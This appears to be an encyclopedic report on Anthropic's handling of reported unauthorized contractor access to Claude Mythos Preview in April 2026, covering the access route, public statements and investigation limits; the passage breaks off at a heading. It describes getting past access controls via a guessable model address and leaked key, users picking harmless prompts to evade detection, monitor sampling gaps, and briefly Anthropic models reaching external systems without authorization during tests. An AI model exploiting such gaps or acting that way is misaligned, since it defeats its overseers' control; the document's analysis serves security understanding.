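# Anthropic's response to the unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

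## The restricted model and the reported unauthorized access

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model from the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but declined to release it to the public because it was unusually good at breaking into software. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people on the chat platform Discord had been using the model without permission. Anthropic said the same day that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through the systems of a vendor, an outside company that it pays for work on its models. Several headlines treated this statement as confirmation of the access, although Anthropic had confirmed only that it was investigating.

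### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, attributes the model's hacking skill to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. In a few weeks of testing, the company used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

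The same skill helps defenders fix software flaws and attackers exploit them, so Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced together with the model, lets selected organizations use Mythos Preview to search their own software and the open-source code that others depend on, with Anthropic paying for up to $100 million of usage. Anthropic planned to release models this capable more widely only once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to test those safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model. In April, much of the protection therefore depended on controlling who could use the model.

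Not everyone accepts Anthropic's account of the danger. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the US government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. The technology blog Daring Fireball argued in *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) that either the April access was a colossal failure or Anthropic had exaggerated the risk.

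That dilemma is too simple, because a model can be dangerous when a skilled intruder uses it and still do no harm when hobbyists do. But it does suggest a fair way to judge the response, which is by Anthropic's own description of the stakes. A company that withholds a product because criminals or hostile states might misuse it has to treat unauthorized use of that product as serious, whatever outsiders think of the marketing.

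### Partners, government users and vendors

The publicity in April was about the partners that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

Parts of the US government also had the model. Anthropic's launch post mentioned only discussions with US officials, but on April 22, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed reports that two agencies already had access: the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Treasury was seeking it. In June, a US official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had already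 told a hearing that the tool broke into almost all of those systems within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so Warner's account remains second-hand.

Vendors, by contrast, need access because their contractors evaluate Anthropic's models or help train them. The contractors may do this in a vendor environment, a computer system set aside for that work and separate from the service that paying customers use. Vendors attract little attention because they are not customers and are not listed as launch partners.

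David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, gave a popular explanation of the April access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to the model and that a leak was bound to happen. He may well be right about the numbers, but the route Bloomberg described ran through a vendor's contractor, not a partner's employee, so a shorter list of partners would not have closed it.

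### Using a model and holding its weights

A trained model is a large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer. Someone who uses a model through an interface doesn't receive the weights. Their request goes to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Partners used Mythos Preview this way, through Anthropic's programming interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

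The operator of an interface can record requests, refuse some of them, and withdraw access from one account or from everyone, but once a model's weights have been copied, nobody can withdraw access to the copy. To comply with a government directive, Anthropic disabled two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers in June 2026, the Associated Press reported.

Bloomberg's source described finding the model's online location and giving it tasks, which is use through an interface. The Fortune article also describes people reaching a model that somebody else was running, although the word "leaked" in its headline suggests that a file was passed around. If Bloomberg's account is right, closing the route would end the use, but users would still have any answers they had saved.

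### Bloomberg's account of the route

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) appeared on the evening of April 21, Universal Time. Its sources were one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, and documentation that Bloomberg viewed. According to that person, a few members of a private internet forum first got into Mythos on April 7, the day of Anthropic's announcement, and had used it regularly since.

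Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints fuller passages describing how the group gained access. The forum was a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly by using bots to search for details left on unsecured websites. One person worked for a third-party contractor and had permission to use Anthropic models and the software for evaluating them. The group then made an educated guess about Mythos Preview's online location, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said a recent data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed details of that format. The group also tried internet search tools that security researchers commonly use. The source added that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

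To back this up, the person gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to the passage that Daring Fireball quotes. The demonstration is the strongest evidence in the story. It indicates that the person could reach something that reporters took to be Mythos Preview, and that the route still worked on the day they watched. There is only the person's word for when the access began, how many people had it and what they did with it.

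Bloomberg's source was probably involved in the access. In the reprinted passages, Bloomberg uses "the person" both for its source and for the worker with the contractor's access, which suggests they were the same individual. If so, the source knew the route first-hand but also had every reason to describe the group as harmless. The articles by SiliconANGLE and Quiroz-Gutierrez and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* retell Bloomberg's story, so all four articles rely on the same source for the route.

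Bloomberg's passages refer to the "access" that a contractor had. In retelling the story, SiliconANGLE and The Decoder wrote that the group used the contractor's "credentials", meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a user's identity to a system. These could be different failures. If a contractor shared a password with friends, they could sign in as the contractor, and the remedy begins with cancelling the password. But a contractor might also sign in properly and then open a model outside the assignment, which would mean the system does not check what each user is allowed to reach. Bloomberg's wording fits either case, and the more specific word, "credentials", has no visible source.

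Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the episode required no sophisticated attack, only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess on the first day. He was commenting on the published story and had no separate knowledge of the case. If the story is accurate, his point holds. Making an address hard to guess does not secure it, and permission to evaluate some Anthropic models does not necessarily include permission to use this one. A well-built system checks at every request whether the user has permission to use the requested model.

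### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a security breach on April 2, five days before the Mythos launch, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The attack came through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group known as TeamPCP had planted code in the library to steal credentials. The code was removed within hours of its discovery, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

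How much the hackers took is much less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and it published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* listed only three confirmed facts: the LiteLLM attack had hit Mercor, Mercor had contained it, and at least one major client had paused work.

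By April 4 the breach had also set off investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Anthropic therefore had reason, before it launched Mythos Preview, to ask what Mercor had exposed. Only Bloomberg's source links the breach to the April access, and the link concerns only the format of model locations. If the source is right, outsiders could have known that format before launch day, and Anthropic put its most sensitive model at a location they could guess from it. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company for which the contractor had evaluated models, for security reasons, so its report does not show that the company was Mercor, the source of the leaked details.

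### The jobs of an incident response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the usual American benchmark for handling such a case. It is the current guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, which numbers it SP 800-61 Revision 3. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, so it does not bind Anthropic.

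The guidance uses federal law's definition of an incident, which covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers a violation, or an imminent threat of one, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. An incident therefore doesn't require a break-in, and a contractor's use of legitimate access for a forbidden purpose would qualify. Deciding whether an incident has happened often takes further analysis, so a company can reasonably announce an investigation before it confirms anything.

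Nelson and colleagues sort the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. The previous edition, from 2012, drew a circle in which a team prepared, dealt with an incident and then reviewed it, usually after a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the new edition has lessons flowing back throughout. It deliberately leaves out detailed technique, which changes too fast for a fixed document. Applied to unauthorized use of a hosted AI model, its functions come down to six jobs, which overlap in time:

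1. Communicate. The press sometimes learns of an incident through channels other than the company's own spokespeople, and Nelson and colleagues recommend having a media strategy ready for this. The public learned of the April access from Bloomberg.

2. Establish the scope. Incident handlers verify that something happened and then collect and analyze the evidence. For a hosted model that means finding out which accounts reached which models, from what date, and what they asked for. The main evidence is the access log, a record of which account sent which request to a system, and when.

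3. Contain. Containment ends the unauthorized access and stops it spreading. It is harder when another company runs part of the system, so the guidance wants contracts to define in advance how the parties divide responsibilities, including who may shut off a service in an emergency.

4. Fix the cause. Closing one account would leave a guessable location, and any missing check on permissions, just as they were. The guidance also warns that service providers often hold privileged access, and that their clients should plan for a malicious insider or a break-in there.

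5. Notify. Laws, regulations and contracts may oblige a company to tell particular people about an incident. A press statement does not discharge those duties, and the people with a claim to hear may need details that the public does not.

6. Publish the lessons. Nelson and colleagues want lessons to reach the people who can use them as soon as responders identify them, often before recovery is over. They do not require a public report. The argument for one in this case is that AI companies share vendors, as Mercor's list of customers shows, and a weakness at one of them may be a weakness at the others.

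## What Anthropic said publicly

Anthropic made two public statements that bear on the April access. In April it gave news outlets one sentence about an investigation and added an assurance about its own systems. In August it disclosed, in a long report on the risks of its models, that contractors had used Claude Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. It therefore confirmed an inquiry in April and unauthorized access in August. By date, the record looks like this:

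- April 21, to Bloomberg: A spokesperson said Anthropic was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview". The sentence ended with the supposed route, "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Fortune (2026) relayed it two days later.
- April 21, to the news agency AFP: The spokesperson gave the same sentence, which appears in AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026).
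- About the same time, to TechCrunch and Techopedia: Both technology sites received the sentence too, according to the trade publication VKTR and Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*.
- April 21 and 22, the assurance: Several outlets reported Anthropic as adding that it had no evidence of wider damage. They worded this differently.
- April 23, to Fortune: Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.
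- August 14, in its second Risk Report: Anthropic confirmed that contractors had used the model without permission.
- October 26, in its share prospectus: Anthropic admitted in general terms that people had got around its safeguards.

No public statement by Anthropic on the matter has come to light from the almost four months between April 23 and August 14.

### The sentence of April 21

In its April statement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized use. It did not say whether the allegation was true or even likely, or give the date the inquiry began, which would have shown whether the company knew of the problem before journalists called. The "report" could have been Bloomberg's story or a warning sent to the company.

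Many outlets treated the access as fact. AFP quoted Anthropic's sentence in full, but its story began by saying that Anthropic was investigating unauthorized access. The financial newswire Newsquawk went further and stated outright that the access had happened in its headline, *Anthropic's Mythos was accessed by unauthorized users* (2026), as did the security research company IANS in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

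In April, Anthropic told every outlet that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access. Some later write-ups say that it had confirmed the access itself by April 29, but its statements from that month do not support this. *Anthropic Mythos Unauthorized Access* (2026), a late-April summary by the security company Red Sky Alliance, also separated what Anthropic had acknowledged from details that nobody had publicly confirmed or denied, including the possibility that outsiders could reproduce the model's abilities beyond Anthropic's control.

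The sentence names only one model. Bloomberg's source had said that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and Anthropic did not respond to that part of the story. In August, Anthropic said the contractors had used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The April sentence was accurate but covered less than Anthropic eventually found.

The closing phrase, "one of our third-party vendor environments", shows that Anthropic had more than one, but it doesn't identify the vendor or who ran the system. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had traced the access to a vendor environment or was repeating the report's claim.

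Anthropic's term "third-party" also influenced whom people blamed. Techopedia wrote of "the carelessness of an external development partner", although Anthropic had not said whose mistake it was. The August disclosure points more toward Anthropic itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the flaw was on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, which Anthropic called "our human feedback platforms". The word "our" doesn't establish who built or operated them, but it makes Techopedia's conclusion look premature. Anthropic's wording in April had allowed for that conclusion.

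### The assurance about Anthropic's systems

Outlets reported Anthropic's assurance differently. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor environment. Newsquawk reported that there was no evidence of an impact on Anthropic's systems, while The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* limited that assurance to "core systems".

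All three outlets paraphrased Anthropic, and their versions differ in substance, so its exact claim remains uncertain. A claim that nothing touched Anthropic's systems would be hard to reconcile with any use of a hosted model. A claim about "core systems" is easier to defend, because the phrase suggests internal networks and perhaps wherever Anthropic stores the model's weights.

On any of these readings, Bloomberg's whole story could still be true. A group could have used the model every day for two weeks through the vendor environment without going beyond it. Bloomberg's source had described people using a restricted model, but Anthropic's assurance covered only a deeper break-in, which the source had not described. How reassuring it was also depends on what Anthropic had checked by then, which the next section covers.

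The paraphrases refer to "the access" and "the activity" as if Anthropic accepted that something had happened. That wording could reflect what the company told reporters, or reporters could have shortened a more careful remark. It is not enough evidence to say that Anthropic confirmed the access in April.

### Unattributed details in the April coverage

Two further details circulated with the official sentence. Techopedia attributed them to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the activity appeared to involve an external development platform rather than the production API, the programming interface that paying customers use. They also said there was no evidence at that stage that the incident had gone beyond the platform or affected Anthropic's internal infrastructure. SiliconANGLE attributed a very similar assurance to Anthropic, but Techopedia did not say where its sources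 worked, so their remarks can't count as a company statement.

AFP also wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors who help with model development. That may be true of the number of companies, but it gives a poor idea of how many people were involved. In its August report, Anthropic said about 50,000 people had access through its human feedback platforms over roughly a year.

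### The August disclosure

In its periodic Risk Report, Anthropic assesses whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The August 14 edition is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. The Next Web reported on its passage about the vendor incident, as did the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

By these accounts, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and annotate training material, had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. This gave them an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. During that time, the model ran without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

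Anthropic said it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. It also said nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. The access ran through the vendor environment and not the production API, as Techopedia's unnamed sources had said in April.

Neither retelling mentions Bloomberg or Discord, so the link to the April access rests on how closely the retellings match Bloomberg's account. Both versions describe unauthorized use of Mythos Preview in April, through a vendor, by people who could also reach other Anthropic models. The dates also match closely, since the use that Bloomberg's source described had lasted exactly two weeks when the story appeared.

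The accounts differ on who was involved and how they got in. Bloomberg described a handful of Discord users, one with a contractor's access, who made a lucky guess at the model's location. Anthropic described several contractors and a stolen key. Both could be true, since somebody with a key still has to know where to send a request. Neither retelling of the August report indicates whether the contractors shared the key with anyone else. Sharing it would matter because a stranger on Discord, unlike a contractor with an employer, may not be known to anybody.

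The August passage very probably describes the April access, since both involve the same model, the same fortnight and the same kind of route. If so, August 14 is the first known date on which Anthropic publicly confirmed the access. The confirmation covers contractors' use of the model, but not everything that Bloomberg's source said.

The following month, Anthropic also published *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models. The report lists actors including suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but not contractors who went beyond their assignments.

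### The share prospectus

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells stock to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). A specific account of the April access in the filing would carry particular weight, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus.

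ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted Anthropic as conceding that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This doesn't amount to a disclosure of the April access, because it would be true even if that access had never happened. It also refers to the safeguards that detect and block misuse or misbehavior of the models. Somebody who obtains a key to a model may never need to circumvent those, especially if some of them are switched off.

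Anthropic did report some specific incidents to investors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) describes a passage about four AI models that had reached external systems during security tests. The April incident differed in that people, not models, gained the improper access. The quoted passages do not show whether Anthropic named the April incident elsewhere in the filing.

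### A short first statement or a fuller one

Anthropic had good reasons to say little on the first day, April 21, when it said it was "investigating a report". The story relied on one anonymous source, and Anthropic still had to check it. A company that gives details before checking them may have to withdraw them, and people who acted on them may have wasted their time or protected the wrong thing. Details can also help others gain access the same way if the route is still open.

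These reasons weaken quickly, though. Techopedia noted that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had removed data or when the alleged access took place. On April 23 Fortune, relying on Bloomberg, still reported that the group had access. If the August account is accurate and concerns the same incident, Anthropic had probably closed the route by then, since it was already investigating on April 21 and says it needed less than a day. This is not certain, because Anthropic may have counted from when it confirmed the tip rather than when it received it. But if the route was closed, Anthropic could have corrected a worrying and widely repeated claim in one more sentence, without helping an imitator.

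Anthropic said only that it was investigating, which also left the public dependent on Bloomberg's source, an anonymous participant who was hardly neutral. Partners might have learned more in private.

A second statement in late April could have been short. Anthropic might have said that some contractors had used the model without permission, that it had blocked their means of access, and that it was still checking what they had done. It could have withheld the vendor's name and the nature of the flaw. The main objection is that a partial confirmation invites questions that investigators can't yet answer, and a later correction can damage trust more than a few weeks of silence. A company can reduce that risk by saying which findings are provisional.

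Anthropic deserves some credit for its August disclosure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the company's report revealed a lot of information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He had been skeptical of such reports but changed his mind, assuming that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic's rules allow the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, to request an external review of the report that could test this assumption, but the Trust had not requested one.

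Timing is the weaker part. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so months can pass before a serious incident appears in one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. By that reasoning, it should have published the basic facts much sooner. Developers that use similar platforms and the same vendors could have begun checking in the spring without the full 186-page report.

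## Finding out what the group did with the model

Anthropic's August report gave a cause and a duration for the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview, but what the users did with the model is much less clear. The accounts of the report by The Next Web and ai.rud.is do not describe a single request, so the only description comes from Bloomberg's anonymous source. An investigation had five questions to answer:

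| Question | Best public evidence | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the model? | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, according to Anthropic (The Next Web) | Vendor access logs, and accounts tied to named people |
| For how long? | About two weeks, according to Anthropic (The Next Web) | Anthropic's request logs |
| For what? | Simple websites and no hacking, according to Bloomberg's source (Slashdot) | Stored prompts and answers |
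| What else did they reach? | Several models, according to Anthropic (The Next Web) | Request logs, and a list of the models each key could open |
| Did others use the same route? | Nothing public settles this | A list of every key that the flaw exposed |

### Who used the model, and for how long

Anthropic's count of a few contractors is better evidence than Bloomberg's "handful of users" because Anthropic could check its own records first. The count may still be too low, since an access log identifies an account or a key, not the person using it. If each contractor has a separate account and the vendor knows who holds it, investigators can quickly trace a request to a name. But if several people share an account, or a contractor passes a key to friends on Discord, they appear in the log as one user. Investigators then have to tell them apart by weaker clues, such as the internet address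 behind each request and the hours of activity.

Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) said that unauthorized users had exploited vendors' shared accounts and API keys. It attributed this to Bloomberg, but the Bloomberg passages that Slashdot reprints mention neither. Anthropic's August account confirmed that a key was involved. The use of shared accounts, which would make the users harder to count, remains unconfirmed.

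The key may also have made it hard to tell who was using it. If it belonged to the data collection platform with the flaw, Anthropic's logs would list the platform as the sender of both the improper requests and the ordinary ones. Investigators would need the platform's sign-in records to see who was active at the time. If nobody had kept those, even complete logs at Anthropic might not identify anyone.

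The evidence on duration is stronger because Anthropic's figure of roughly two weeks fits the reported use from April 7 to at least April 21. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported that the group told Bloomberg the starting date, but Bloomberg cited only one person, so Anthropic's figure is valuable support.

The route was open before the model launched, so an investigation that began at the launch could have missed earlier use of other models. The investigation should start from the day the flaw appeared.

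Failed attempts can also help establish the dates. According to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*, the group tried several ways in before one worked. A wrong guess at a model's location normally produces a server error, and if the operator logs those errors, the logs can show when the guessing started and whether anyone else was guessing.

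### What the users asked the model to do

Bloomberg's source said the group had not given the model any cybersecurity prompts and preferred tasks such as building simple websites. Security Boulevard quotes the source as saying the members were interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them".

But the source also gave a second reason, that the users chose these tasks to avoid detection by Anthropic. Both reasons may be true, but the second makes the first less reassuring, because someone who avoids hacking prompts for fear of detection could behave differently once that fear is gone. If the source's account is right, the users also knew they weren't supposed to have access, which rules out an innocent mistake.

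The group's disguise only makes sense if they expected Anthropic to look at what people asked rather than who was asking. The disguise seems to have worked, since Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip.

There is some independent reason to believe the harmless version of events. Tim Mackey, head of software supply chain risk strategy at the security company Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was effectively a challenge, like a hacking contest in which claiming access counts as success. People who want to claim access have little need to attack anyone, but they do have a reason to exaggerate what they reached. Mackey's explanation therefore supports what the source said about motive but casts doubt on the source's larger claims.

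Only the stored prompts and answers could show what the group did with the model. A log showing 300 requests in one afternoon would fit either work on a website or a search for flaws in somebody's software. Anthropic kept transcripts of contractors' ordinary work, because it later reviewed transcripts going back to May 2025. It is not clear whether requests sent with the improperly obtained key were stored with them.

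How long a company keeps prompts also limits what it can find. Anthropic is moving toward keeping them for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic said it had caught several attacks that way in which attackers used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer. With 30-day retention, investigators who received a tip on April 21 would have had prompts back to about March 22. Those would cover all the reported use of Mythos Preview after its launch, but perhaps not the first weeks of the open route. The investigators would also have had to stop the automatic deletion at once.

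Some business customers insist on zero data retention, which means that Anthropic does not keep their prompts. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This monitoring can flag a request when it arrives, but it is much less help to an investigator who thinks of a new question two weeks later and has no prompts to reread.

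Even without prompts, the number of requests could help show whether the group was attempting distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Anthropic's August report put the volume needed for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, according to ai.rud.is. Over two weeks, that is more than 700 a day, far more than a few people building simple websites by hand would probably produce.

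### What else they reached, and who else got in

Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased models. Hackread found no confirmed evidence for this in April, and Anthropic's August report only partly supports it. The Next Web's account of that report names only Mythos Preview, and the other models the contractors used could have already been on sale.

To check the claim, investigators would compare the models the key could access with the models someone used it to access. If the request logs are complete, they show which models the users reached. If the logs have gaps, a careful investigator has to assume that the users reached every model the key could access.

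To find other intruders, investigators need to list every key that the flaw could have exposed and account for each one's use. If they follow only the key named in a tip, they will find only the people who used that key. Anthropic wrote of contractors at "vendors", in the plural, which suggests that it either looked beyond one company or received a tip that already covered more than one. In either case, it could still have missed a user.

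### How much "no evidence" proves

The value of an assurance like the one Anthropic gave in April depends on how likely the search was to find misuse if there had been any. The following example uses invented numbers, not estimates for the April access.

If somebody used the model for harm in 100 of 1,000 incidents like this one, the chance of misuse in a given incident is 10 percent before any search. If the log review catches 80 percent of real misuse and never raises a false alarm, it finds 80 of the 100 bad cases and misses 20. It also finds nothing in the 900 clean incidents. Of the 920 incidents in which the review finds nothing, 20, or about 2.2 percent, involve misuse.

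Now suppose that the review catches only 30 percent of misuse. It misses 70 cases, so it finds nothing in 970 incidents, and about 7.2 percent of those involve misuse. The investigators can truthfully report "no evidence" in both examples, but the weaker search lowers the chance of misuse only from 10 percent to 7.2 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance of misuse before the search and *d* is the share of misuse that the search would catch, the chance of misuse after the search finds nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

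A careful review can have a low catch rate if it covers too few of the relevant records. For example, if misuse is spread evenly across the records, a review that covers three-eighths of them and catches 80 percent of the misuse in that portion catches only 30 percent overall.

Anthropic has already missed an incident in another investigation because it didn't check all the relevant transcripts. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to SecurityWeek, the scan had missed a separate batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found that batch in August while preparing material for an outside investigator. The blogger thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review, and asked whether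 it could be sure of noticing the next problem.

Missing logs can reduce the catch rate to zero. The Next Web reported that the biological-weapons filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged. A search of those logs would have found nothing whether or not a contractor had asked for help with a weapon, so the chance of misuse in the example above would have stayed at 10 percent.

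To fix this, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, go back through every message that people had sent during the period and look for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

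This was a serious review, but it provides little evidence about the April access. It looked for biological content, so it would have passed over hacking. For most of the red-teaming transcripts, it also relied on the assumption that the testers were honest, although Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that red-teaming was a likely way in. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

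Routine monitoring can miss even more than a retrospective review. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors for its internal traffic cover some coding tools completely, but sample only 0.2 percent of other API requests that involve tools and 0.02 percent of the remaining traffic. These monitors are mainly meant to detect misbehaving models, and no public information shows that they covered the contractors. But sampling at these rates could easily miss a small group. At 0.02 percent, a user who sent 500 requests would have less than a one in ten chance of having any of them sampled.

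After a tip, investigators can read every stored request instead of a sample. A company that wants outsiders to rely on its statement that it found "no evidence" should therefore explain which records it searched, what period they covered and what it was looking for. Anthropic could have done this without publishing anyone's prompts.

### The September threat report

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is the most direct public statement about misuse of the Mythos models. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the April access. Only one of its misuse cases, which involved illicit distillation, concerned a Fable or Mythos-class model. That model was probably Fable, because Anthropic mentions an attempt on Fable in the report's section on distillation and says it had seen none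 against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

This is useful evidence because Anthropic had strong reasons to look for misuse of its most dangerous models and was willing to publish embarrassing cases involving its other models. In one, criminals stole an API key from a company and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic was able to identify what they had done with it, including a break-in at a French retail chain. So it can sometimes reconstruct how somebody used a stolen key, which is what the April investigation required.

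The threat report doesn't mention the April access, but this doesn't show that the Discord group's use of the model was harmless. The report covers only the most notable and novel cases Anthropic had found. It also deals with malicious use, so a contractor who built a website with a model he wasn't allowed to use would not belong in it. The omission is consistent with the source's account of harmless use, but also with a decision to treat the matter as a security incident and report it elsewhere.

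The scope of the search is also uncertain. The report's section on cyber operations says "no malicious activity was found" on Fable or Mythos, and adds that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The contractors used a version without the biological filters, and it is unclear which other safeguards it had. If the threat team searched only the service that customers use, its finding would not cover the vendor environment.

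### Whether China had the model too

David Lindner of Contrast Security drew a much more alarming conclusion from the April access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, then "it's already been breached by China". He reasoned that a state has more skill and a stronger motive than a group of hobbyists, so it had probably gained access already.

The weak step is the assumption that success depended on skill. The reported route depended on a contractor's access, and a brilliant hacker without it might have failed with the same guess. But a state could recruit or place a contractor, and Anthropic's admission about hiring at its vendors makes that easier to believe. As ai.rud.is noted, Anthropic also says that its protections for model weights are not designed to stop the most sophisticated state hackers. Lindner was therefore right that a state could plausibly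 have got in, but he offered no evidence that one had.

In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had restricted the export of Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed the model, according to one unnamed person. It was unclear which organization had gained access, how it had done so or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the restrictions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the restrictions to a way around the safeguards on Fable 5.

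Albergotti's account doesn't connect the suspicion to the vendor route, so it can't show that anyone else used the same flaw. The suspicion may still be well founded, since governments often have intelligence that they don't publish.

The threat report contains a small piece of evidence that the Chinese AI company Zhipu did not have Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up when the safeguards got in the way. Zhipu then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. A company with free use of Mythos Preview would have had less reason to do this. The episode is hardly evidence against a Chinese intelligence service having had the model, since such a service would be unlikely to share access with a commercial developer.

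## Closing the vendor route and controlling contractor access

Anthropic says it ended the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April, soon after learning of it. According to The Next Web, the company contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the access route the same day. Containing the incident and closing the route were probably separate tasks. Cancelling a stolen API key takes minutes and locks out everyone who has a copy. Repairing the flaw that exposed the key can take longer, and until someone does, a contractor can get another key.

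### When the access ended

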